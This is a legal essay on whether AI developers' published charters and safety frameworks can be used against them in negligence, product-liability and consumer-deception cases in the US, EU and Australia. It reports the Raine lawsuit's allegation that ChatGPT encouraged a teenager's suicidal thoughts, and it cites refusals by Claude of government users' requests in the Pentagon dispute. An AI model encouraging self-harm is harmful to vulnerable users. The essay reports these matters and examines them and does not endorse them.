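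Judges in these cases also asked whom a standard addressed and when it appeared. Timing is important for charters because developers revise them often. Courts more readily accepted a later standard as proof that a precaution was feasible than as proof of what an industry had known earlier. A test that a developer adds to its charter in June is therefore weak evidence of what it knew in March. If the developer added the test because of the accident, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would stop the worker from using the change to prove negligence. The worker could still use it to prove that the test was feasible if the developer denied that.

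Hurwitz and Lu describe their survey's sample as incomplete and sort cases into categories without calculating rates, so "almost never" is a judgement rather than a count. They disclose that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote the first draft of the survey and of its application to AI, which they then revised. Some errors remain in the article. One footnote merges two unrelated cases, *Estate of Hicks v. Dana Companies* and *Church Insurance v. Trippe Manufacturing*, into one nonexistent case. Another attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to *The T. J. Hooper*, but Hand's discussion of custom does not contain it.

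The main finding is still credible because it agrees with the Restatement and with decisions outside the sample. One case the article cites, *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), is close to the warehouse example. A company's truck backed into a police officer in Massachusetts and killed him. The truck had no working reversing alarm, which the company's safety policy required. The state's highest court upheld the company's conviction for vehicular homicide and held that the jury could treat the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence.

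### The Hand formula applied to a promised test

Hand's formula compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, so a developer can break its charter without being negligent. A developer might promise to run a particular test before every release, then release a model without it. If the test would have cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point, its expected saving is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. Skipping the test breaks the charter whatever the test costs, but under the formula it is negligent only if the test costs less than $5 million.

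| | Test costs $2 million | Test costs $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | $5 million | $5 million |
| Net benefit of testing | $3 million | −$15 million |
| Did the developer break its charter? | Yes | Yes |
| Does skipping the test look negligent? | Yes | No |

In the cheaper case, the charter shows that the danger was foreseeable, because a company that promises to test for a danger must have thought of it. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) similarly think that developers' own acknowledgements of misuse risk will tend to show that the risk was foreseeable. The charter is also evidence that the test was feasible, because companies do not usually promise tests they believe to be impossible. The plaintiff still needs experts and the developer's internal records to establish the numbers in the table, which the charter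 does not supply.

The charter is weaker evidence that the developer thought the test was worth its cost. A company may make an expensive promise to attract customers or reassure politicians, even if the test prevents little harm.

In the expensive case, the charter proves the same knowledge and feasibility, but neither changes the comparison of costs. The developer can admit that it broke its promise and still argue that a reasonable company would have skipped the test. A jury may be sceptical, especially if the developer calculated the $20 million figure only after being sued. Estimates made before the release would be far more convincing.

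The formula also applies to cheaper alternatives. A partial version of the test might have cost $3 million and cut the risk by 0.8 percentage points, a reduction worth $4 million. A developer that reasonably rejected the full test would then look negligent for doing nothing.

The probabilities are usually the most contested figures. If the test costs $2 million, it is worth running if it cuts the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points, since 0.004 × $500 million is $2 million. If it costs $20 million, it would have to cut the risk by at least four points. Two honest experts could easily disagree by that much about a new model's risk.

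Even a plaintiff who proves breach can lose on causation. If the test would have reduced the risk from 1.5% to 0.5%, it would have prevented two out of three such accidents, so it probably would have prevented this one. If it would have reduced the risk from 4% to 3%, it would have prevented only one in four. The expected saving is $5 million in both cases, but on these figures alone only the first plaintiff shows that the missing test more likely than not caused the injury. In practice, the plaintiff would look for more specific proof, for example by running the test on the same model to see if it finds the fault.

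### What a disclaimer does to a document's value as evidence

A non-enforcement clause has little effect on a charter's use as evidence of reasonable care, because it does not change the facts that the charter helps to prove. Medical guidelines offer the closest test of this claim.

Professional bodies publish treatment recommendations and often add that these are not binding or do not set a legal standard of care. Patients and doctors both cite the recommendations in court, with mixed results.

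New York's highest court gave guidelines no weight in *Diaz v. New York Downtown Hospital* (2002). A patient alleged that a male technician had sexually assaulted her during an ultrasound. Her expert relied on American College of Radiology guidelines about having a female staff member present. The court upheld judgment for the hospital because the expert had given no factual basis for her view that the guidelines reflected accepted hospital practice.

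*Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990) reached the opposite result. A patient suffered brain damage from lack of oxygen during surgery in 1987, and argued that the hospital should have had a device that monitors carbon dioxide in the breath. The anaesthetists' professional standards at the time only "encouraged" its use. The District of Columbia's appeals court still upheld a verdict against the hospital. Other hospitals already used the monitors, and the hospital's own anaesthesia department had warned in a purchase request that the hospital would fail to meet the national standard of care without them.

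The guidelines' optional status did not decide either case. The patient in the District of Columbia won because she had other evidence that careful hospitals were following the recommendation. A plaintiff who relies on a charter will usually need similar evidence, whether or not the charter includes a disclaimer.

In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, the Eleventh Circuit (2014) considered guidelines that went further and were meant to control how patients prove negligence. Adams alleged that laboratory staff had missed abnormal cells on her Pap smear slides. Paxton (2015) explains that two professional bodies had issued guidelines in 1998 recommending that experts review such slides blind, without knowing the result, before they testify. Adams's expert had not done so, and the trial judge excluded the expert's evidence.

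The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision. In a passage that Stewart and Peck quote, it described the guidelines as an attempt "to limit how the courts can find the members of the organizations liable". The Volokh Conspiracy's *A regrettable Eleventh Circuit expert testimony ruling* criticises the reversal, and blind review does have a scientific purpose, because an expert who knows that a patient developed cancer may see warning signs more readily. But professional bodies could not dictate the evidence in lawsuits against their members even with a plausible scientific reason, so a developer is unlikely to keep its own charter out of evidence simply by declaring it inadmissible.

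A developer's lawyer has better arguments than the charter's denial of legal force. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. In New York, the lawyer could also argue that the charter demands more than reasonable care. A sentence saying that the developer aims to exceed ordinary practice would support that argument better than a sentence denying legal force, because it makes a factual claim that the developer can try to prove.

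The American Law Institute, which writes the Restatements, has drafted a section on medical malpractice that would let doctors rely on guidelines more than patients could. Under section 6(b), compliance with a "relevant and authoritative" guideline could be enough for a court to find that a doctor met the standard of care, without expert testimony. A patient could not use a doctor's noncompliance in the same way. Stewart and Peck, who were both involved in the project, call the section unfair and say that no court has adopted such a rule. The drafters concede that case law offers it only limited support.

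This proposal would not help most AI developers even if courts extended it beyond medicine, because a company would struggle to show that a document it wrote about itself is authoritative. A legislature could create a similar defence, but that may not achieve much either. Maine gave doctors one in the 1990s and had let it expire by 2000 without any doctor having used it in court.

### The Australian approach

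Australian courts also treat custom as evidence, not the final test. In *Mercer v Commissioner for Road Transport and Tramways* (1936), a tram crashed after its driver collapsed at the controls. The tram had no "dead man's handle", a device that stops a vehicle when the driver lets go. Tramways generally did not use one, but the High Court held that a jury could find the operator negligent.

In New South Wales, section 5B of the *Civil Liability Act 2002* now guides the inquiry. The risk must be foreseeable and not insignificant. The court then considers the probability of harm, its likely seriousness, the burden of taking precautions and the social utility of the activity. The first three correspond to the terms in Hand's formula. The fourth could help a developer whose model is widely useful. A charter could provide evidence on all four, and a developer could not exclude it with a notice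 under the state's *Evidence Act 1995* or the American federal rules.

Section 5O of the *Civil Liability Act* gives professional practice more weight than American negligence law usually gives custom. A professional is not liable for acting in a way that peers in Australia widely accept as competent, unless the court considers the peers' opinion irrational. An AI company would have to show that it was practising a profession, which is doubtful for software developers. It would also need evidence of what its peers accept. Its own charter could not prove that, but similar charters from many developers might help.

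### Published rules in the Character.AI and OpenAI lawsuits

Plaintiffs have already begun to use developers' rules in court, though not mainly to claim that a developer broke a promise. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character and Google over her son's suicide. She alleged that Google had earlier declined to release a chatbot that Character's founders built while working there, because it fell short of Google's safety standards. If true, this would help to show what both companies knew about the risks. It would also let her use Google's standards against Character, as Hand used one towing line's purchase of radios against another tug owner.

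In May 2025, the federal court in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Hurwitz and Lu note reports of a settlement in January 2026, on undisclosed terms and subject to court approval. They warn that early settlements like this may delay the rulings that would clarify how courts treat AI standards.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the plaintiffs use a charter more directly, basing part of their case on OpenAI's Model Spec. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. According to their complaint, OpenAI's rules required its models to refuse requests for copyrighted material but only to take extra care with requests about suicide. They amended the complaint in October 2025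 to allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules by replacing earlier guidance to refuse to discuss self-harm with a May 2024 instruction not to end such conversations.

The Raines argue that OpenAI was careless in writing the Model Spec's rules. They therefore do not need to show that OpenAI broke those rules, and evidence that ChatGPT followed them would support the claim. A non-enforcement clause would not help OpenAI against this argument, because the parents are using the document as a dated record of design decisions, not trying to enforce it.

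OpenAI also relies on its published rules. In its November 2025 answer, it denied causing Adam's death and cited terms of use that barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred all users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These allegations and defences are not court findings. But the terms of use create a problem for OpenAI, because a rule against minors using ChatGPT without a parent's consent is also evidence that the company foresaw that they might.

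### Charters under strict product liability

Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so a developer's care should matter less. In *Garcia*, the court allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, other American courts have often declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one, and the mix of strict and negligence-like rules varies by state.

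That variation affects what a charter can prove. Pennsylvania excludes evidence that a design complied with industry standards, because such evidence shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023). In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), the California Supreme Court allowed evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether a safer design was practical, but not to show that the manufacturer had been careful. A California developer could therefore cite other companies' charters to show what was technically possible, but not to show that it had been careful itself.

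A charter about model behaviour might also support a claim that the model has a manufacturing defect. A product has such a defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. A plaintiff could argue that a document like the Model Spec is the intended design and that a model which violates it is defective. This argument is untested. Manufacturing defects usually affect a few items in a batch, whereas every copy of a model has the same learned weights, so a court might well treat the fault as a design defect instead.

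The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software and applies, through member states' national laws, to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how the manufacturer presented it. A developer's public promise to test its models for dangerous faults could therefore raise the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, even if the developer calls the promise unenforceable. A manufacturer also cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person under the directive.

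## How regulators treat a charter that says it is not binding

When a developer breaks a promise, a regulator can act against it for misleading the public, without enforcing the promise itself or waiting for someone to be hurt. In the warehouse case, the regulator would have to show that the testing promise misled customers about what they were buying, but not that the promise was binding. California and New York have gone further by making it unlawful for the largest developers to depart from their published safety frameworks.

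### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive practices in American commerce. To count as deceptive under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice must be likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, that a particular customer relied on the statement, that anyone lost money, or that there was a contract. A non-enforcement clause is a defense against anyone who claims the developer owed them the test, but the FTC does not claim that.

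A promise can be honest when a company makes it. The warehouse developer may have fully intended to test every model when it published its charter, and only later fallen behind schedule. But the charter stayed on its website, where new customers would take it as a description of what the company was doing. That description became false once the developer began selling the untested model. The developer could have avoided the problem by telling customers before the release that it had skipped the test.

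Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so the injured worker cannot sue under it. The FTC usually cannot collect a penalty for a first deception under section 5 alone, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed the agency's main way of getting refunds for consumers. A first case therefore tends to end with an order forbidding further deception. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and a single false statement shown to many people can produce many violations.

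### Vague praise and checkable claims

The FTC does not pursue puffery that ordinary consumers would not take seriously, so a developer faces little risk in describing its model as "the assistant you'll love." The risk is greater for claims that are easier to check.

Codes of ethics are usually vague. In *Retail Wholesale & Department Store Union v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders argued that HP's published code of conduct was misleading because its chief executive had broken it. The Ninth Circuit held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" and does not imply that everyone at the company always follows it. Although this was a securities case, about what matters to investors, the reasoning would help a developer accused of falling short of its mission statement. It would help much less if the developer had named a test and said when it would run it.

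DoNotPay advertised its software as a "robot lawyer", which sounds like puffery, but the FTC alleged that the company had also presented the software as a substitute for a human lawyer's expertise without testing whether its work was that good. DoNotPay settled for $193,000, and the FTC's order took effect in early 2025. Under a long-standing FTC rule, a company that makes an objective claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. A developer should therefore have evidence that its safeguards are effective before it says so.

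A developer might argue that its charter is a contribution to public debate, which American law protects more strongly than advertising and other commercial speech. Nike made this argument in *Kasky v. Nike*. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under state consumer law over press releases and letters defending working conditions at Nike's suppliers' factories. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held by four votes to three that these were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual statements about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the point, and Nike settled for $1.5 million in 2003.

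California voters have since limited private suits of this kind to people who lost money or property, which would exclude Kasky because he had not claimed any loss. A subscriber who paid for a model because of its developer's safety promise might qualify.

### When a disclaimer is enough

A disclaimer defeats a deception charge only if it is prominent and clear enough to change the apparent meaning of the claim and leave an accurate impression. A federal appeals court held this in *Removatron v. FTC* (1989), a case about a machine sold for permanent hair removal.

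A company can mislead people even if its small print is true. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company posted cheques, usually for $3.50, to people and small businesses. It disclosed in fine print on the back that cashing a cheque signed the recipient up for internet service, which it then charged to their phone bill. About 225,000 recipients cashed the cheques, and fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. The Ninth Circuit took this as strong evidence that the mailing had misled them.

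By this standard, "this charter is not legally enforceable" is a poor disclaimer, because customers can still believe that the developer ran the test. "We aim to test every model but sometimes fall short" is better, but it would still mislead customers if the developer had stopped testing altogether. "We did not run this test on this model", placed where customers choose the model, leaves them with no false impression about whether the developer ran it.

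### Google's broken promises about privacy

Google's dealings with the FTC between 2010 and 2013 show how a voluntary statement can lead to a penalty in two steps. In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail. Google had promised in its privacy policy to ask for consent before using people's information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. According to the FTC, Google used Gmail data to build the new network without asking. Some users who declined to join were enrolled in parts of it anyway, and some who joined had the names of their most frequent contacts made public by default.

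No statute had required Google to make that promise, but the FTC charged the company with deception, and Google settled. The final order of October 2011 imposed no fine. It barred Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices or its compliance with any privacy programme, and required independent audits every two years for twenty years.

The second step began almost immediately after the first. In 2011 and 2012 Google placed advertising cookies, small files that track people across websites, on the computers of people using Apple's Safari browser. It had told these users they did not need to opt out, because Safari blocked such cookies by default. Google used an exception in Safari's settings to get past the block.

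The FTC alleged that Google had violated its earlier order by misleading Safari users and by claiming to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group whose members had to disclose how they collected data. The code was private and voluntary, but the FTC alleged that Google deceived the public by saying it followed the code. Google paid $22.5 million in August 2012, then the largest penalty for violating an FTC order, and a federal judge approved the settlement that November. Thirty-seven states and the District of Columbia obtained another $17 million in 2013.

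Google denied liability, so no court ruled on the charges, and the penalty was trivial for a company of its size. But the case is a close precedent for AI charters, because the FTC based its complaint on both the company's own policy and a code it shared with competitors.

### The 2026 proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies the deception test to the design of AI models. The FTC (2026) said it was concerned about companies distorting their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. Commissioners approved the notice 2–0 and took comments until July 31, when the statement was still a proposal.

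According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, the FTC believes that AI companies have told the public, in words or by implication, that their systems are designed to give accurate and useful answers within technical limits. A company that deliberately steers answers towards another goal without adequate disclosure may therefore deceive its users. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally do not count as deception. One example of steering in the proposal, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), is a model trained to use factual answers to correct what its developers consider historical injustices.

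A published charter could serve as a disclosure here. Claude's constitution openly asks the model to weigh helpfulness against the risk of harm, so Anthropic could argue that this objective is not hidden. Under the proposal, that would be a weak defence on its own, because the FTC would require disclosures to be clear and conspicuous. Frankfurt Kurnit report that it rules out burying them in terms of service. The more a model's behaviour departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

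The constitution is 79 pages long, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article. Few people who ask Claude about their tax return will have read it. A short notice in the product would change their expectations more, and the charter could supply the detail.

The FTC could also use the charter against the developer that wrote it. The agency quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they have led consumers to expect, and it could quote a charter in the same way. If a developer wrote that its model always gives its honest best answer, and then trained the model to avoid embarrassing a large advertiser, that sentence would be the misleading claim.

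Three American campaign groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that no neutral, unaltered model exists for developers to distort, because a model becomes useful only after developers have chosen how it should behave. They say an accuracy standard would let the government decide which of those choices are acceptable, contrary to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They compare this to an agency making newspapers carry a prominent warning if it thinks their editors have put ideology before accuracy.

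This objection is strong when applied to policing a model's opinions but weak when applied to policing promises about tests. The groups themselves accept that the FTC keeps "ample authority" over AI companies' security representations and marketing claims. Whether a developer ran a test in March doesn't depend on anyone's politics. The FTC could lose the argument about ideological bias and still bring a case over the warehouse developer's charter.

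Frankfurt Kurnit point out that the proposed statement is not a rule and would create no new obligations even if the FTC adopts it. A December 2025 executive order from President Trump directed the FTC to produce it. The Supreme Court has since let presidents remove commissioners at will, so a later president could have the statement withdrawn or used against different opinions. The deception test is much more stable because it comes from the statute and decades of cases.

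### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is also investigating AI companies for possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported on October 15 that an agency spokesperson had confirmed subpoenas to both companies, in an investigation that began that summer.

*FTC demands Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC's demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. On October 26 the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

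Neither report mentions charters. A safety framework could fall within "safeguarding practices", and a passage from a constitution could appear in marketing, but it would be a guess to say that the FTC is looking for either. Incident reports and advertising together suit a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company knew with what it told customers. The FTC can also examine unfair practices, which cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, even if the company made no misleading statement. The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

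### The European test for codes of conduct

European Union law deals with broken voluntary commitments directly. Article 6(2)(b) of the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) treats it as misleading for a business to break a commitment in a code of conduct if four conditions hold:

1. The business has undertaken to be bound by the code.
2. The commitment is firm and not merely aspirational, and someone can verify whether the business has kept it.
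3. The business indicates in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it.
4. The breach is likely to lead an average consumer to make a choice, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made.

The second condition sorts the promises in AI charters fairly well.

| Statement | Firm? | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hopes for Claude's character | No | No |
| Anthropic's commitment to preserve the weights of deployed models | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Yes, by inspecting its records and storage |
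| The Paris Call's support for outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Doubtful, because the company can judge what is appropriate | Only in part |
| The warehouse developer's promise to test every model before release | Yes | Yes |

A non-enforcement clause has more effect under this article than under American law. A company that tells consumers it is not bound by its code probably does not meet the first and third conditions. President Trump's phrase "morally binding" would be harder to classify, because the directive does not require the business to claim that it is legally bound.

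The article may also not cover a charter that one company wrote for itself. The directive defines a code as rules for "traders who undertake to be bound", which fits a joint pledge such as the Paris Call better than it fits Claude's constitution.

These gaps matter less because Article 6(1) separately prohibits false or deceptive information about a product's main characteristics and the extent of a trader's commitments. A developer that falsely claims to have tested its model can break Article 6(1) even without a code of conduct. The directive also has an outright ban on falsely claiming to have signed a code. National authorities enforce these rules, and in coordinated cross-border cases the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in the countries concerned. Since 2022, harmed consumers have also had a right to remedies such as compensation. The directive protects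 individuals buying for private purposes, so the logistics firm in the warehouse example would have to rely on other law.

Since September 27, 2026, the EU has required companies that make claims about their future environmental performance to back them with public, verifiable commitments, a realistic plan with measurable targets, and regular checks by an independent expert. An aspiration without a plan counts as misleading. No equivalent rule covers promises about AI safety, so a developer can still say that it hopes to make its models safe and offer no plan for doing so.

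### Misleading conduct in Australia

Section 18 of the *Australian Consumer Law* forbids businesses from engaging in conduct that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. As in the United States, a business can break this rule without intending to mislead anyone. Unlike section 5 of the American act, section 18 lets private parties sue, including both consumers and other businesses.

Under section 4, a statement about the future, such as a promise, is also misleading in Australia if the person who made it had no reasonable grounds for it. The court assumes there were none unless the defendant produces evidence that there were. If the warehouse developer had promised in January to test every model that year, it would need to show that it had the staff, money and time to do so when it made the promise. A document saying that the promise had no legal force would not help, because it is not evidence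 that the developer could keep the promise.

The same approach applies to voluntary standards. Mercer Superannuation, a pension fund manager, offered "sustainable" investment options that it said excluded companies involved in alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels, but the options held shares in dozens of such companies. Although no law required Mercer to exclude them, the Federal Court ordered it in 2024 to pay A$11.3 million under a parallel statute for financial services.

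Australian courts are sceptical of small print too. In *ACCC v TPG Internet* (2013), TPG had advertised broadband for A$29.99 a month in large type, and disclosed less prominently that customers also had to rent a phone line for A$30. The High Court held that the advertisements' dominant message was misleading and restored a A$2 million penalty. On that reasoning, a disclaimer at the end of a charter would not stop a prominent safety promise on a product page from being misleading.

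Breaching section 18 does not carry a penalty. A regulator seeking one would rely on the neighbouring ban on false statements about goods and services, for which the maximum for a company is A$50 million or more. The injured worker is again excluded, because the legislation generally bars damages for death or personal injury in such claims. The logistics firm could sue for the cost of its damaged machinery and lost business if the developer's promise had misled it.

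### California and New York make the framework compulsory

Deception law does not require developers to promise anything, but California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires the largest ones to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". This requirement applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if their annual revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

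The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. Fryc notes in *Incentives or Obligations?* that it must also disclose whether and how far the developer incorporates national and international standards. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

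A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If a developer stated in its framework that the document had no legal force, the attorney general could ignore the statement, because the duty comes from the statute and the framework only determines what the duty requires.

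New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, or RAISE Act, follows the same design after amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Is departing from the framework a violation? | Yes | Yes |
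| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who may sue | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Both laws largely let the developer decide what its framework says. California does not specify which tests a company must run or how much risk is too much, so a vague framework gives a company less to violate than a precise one. A company must at least describe its approach to each listed subject, but the attorney general would have trouble proving that it had departed from a sentence such as "we assess risks as appropriate".

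SB 53 also prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements, even outside its framework, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 commitments in a framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so departing from the policy may not by itself violate the law, but a false statement in the policy about the same risks could.

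The warehouse worker gains little from either law. The accident is far below the catastrophic threshold, and private individuals cannot sue for the penalties. In a catastrophe, an injured Californian might argue that a violation of SB 53 should count in a negligence claim. California's *Evidence Code* presumes negligence when a defendant's violation of a statute causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. No court has decided whether that presumption applies to SB 53.

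Federal law could override both acts. Congress can displace state law by statute, and a court can set aside a state law that conflicts with a federal one. In its July proposal, the FTC argued that state laws are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. Its main example was Colorado's AI law, which in the FTC's view pushes companies to alter accurate answers to avoid liability for discrimination.

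That argument does not fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act well, because a company can publish a safety framework and follow it without changing a factual answer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF also argue that the FTC cannot use a policy statement to displace state laws that Congress has left in place. They are probably right, since a policy statement lacks the force of law. The December 2025 executive order likewise directs federal agencies to oppose state AI laws but cannot repeal them.

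### Voluntary adherence to the EU's code

The European Union combines a voluntary code with compulsory duties. Its AI Act imposes obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further obligations if the models pose systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to show how companies can meet these obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

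Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory may use it to show that it complies with the act, while a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing mostly simplifies a company's dealings with the regulator, because both sides know in advance what evidence to expect. It doesn't give the company immunity or create the formal presumption of compliance that an official European technical standard would.

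Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company made under the code. The fine is for breaking the act, so a signatory that misses a measure in the code but meets the legal duty in another way has a defence.

The safety chapter requires signatories with the most advanced models to write a safety and security framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. A company could add a non-enforcement clause to that framework too, but the clause would not change the duties in the act, and it would be odd in a document meant to persuade a regulator that the company is complying.

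### The Pentagon dispute and Claude's constitution

A government may also treat a charter as a description of how a product works, whether or not the charter is a promise. The US Department of War did this to some extent when it excluded Claude from its supply chain in March 2026. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

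Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum supported the exclusion, blamed the constitution in a CNBC interview quoted in Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. He objected to a company with a "different policy preference that is baked into the model through its constitution". He said this could leave soldiers with "ineffective weapons", according to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*.

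The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude in its account of the facts. Judge Katsas listed training Claude to follow the constitution among the ways Anthropic restricts misuse, alongside blocks on specific tasks such as making biological weapons. He drew on statements by Anthropic founders Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei about how that training shapes the model's values.

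The constitution played an indirect part in the result. In summarising its reasons, the D.C. Circuit relied on the restrictions that Anthropic "encodes" into Claude, on occasions when these had stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and on a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The court did not single out the constitution in that summary, but the document helps to explain what it meant by encoded restrictions. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post on the ruling, quotes a later passage in which the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble and held that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

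Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution to guide Claude and did not intend it to be read as a list of reasons why the product might refuse an order. An official who reads it that way does not care whether anyone could enforce it, so a non-enforcement clause would have been irrelevant. The official's argument becomes stronger the better Claude follows the constitution.

There are good reasons not to read too much into the episode. A parallel ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), set aside a separate designation of Anthropic in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The reasons that the order quotes from Michael's memorandum concern contract terms, Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and its statements to the press, but not the constitution. The government also conceded in that case that Claude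 was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. One refusal that government lawyers cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude rather than the one built for government.

The two courts applied different statutes, so the California decision did not control the one in Washington. The Washington ruling may not be final. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

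## What a non-enforcement clause does to the promises developers make and keep

A developer that expects regulators and injured people to quote its charter has an obvious remedy, which is to promise less. The case for a non-enforcement clause is that it makes this remedy unnecessary. It has three premises:

1. Fear of liability makes developers promise less than they otherwise would.
2. Taking away the right to sue on a charter removes much of that fear.
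3. Fuller promises improve developers' conduct, or at least help outsiders to scrutinise it.

If all three are true, the public gives up a right it could seldom have used and gets better charters in return. The objection is that developers drop unenforceable promises once they become expensive to keep, and that readers who know this give the promises less weight from the start. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Critics of Australia's section 125A made a similar charge of insincerity.

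### Does fear of liability make developers promise less?

Long before AI, American courts worried that using a company's own rules against it would discourage it from having any. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff use a streetcar company's rules as evidence of negligence. The court reasoned that a cautious business may ask more of its staff than the law does, and would be better off with no rules if plaintiffs could use them against it.

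The usual rebuttal is that having no rules is also risky. A company without them still owes reasonable care, will probably have more accidents, and may have to explain to a jury why it gave its staff no guidance. A judge can also tell jurors that a company's rules may demand more than the law does. Most American courts now admit such rules as evidence, and companies still write safety manuals.

This rebuttal is weaker for a charter. A company that scraps an internal rule loses the protection the rule gave, but a developer can stop promising the public that it will run a test and still run it. Fear of liability is therefore more likely to make charters vaguer than to make testing worse.

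Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main form of tort liability for advanced AI, but has the broader concern that liability will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A company that finds a fault can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover such risks, and he wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate them. A non-enforcement clause would do little to solve this problem, because the document a developer has most reason to fear is a test report, which is damaging whether or not the developer promised anything.

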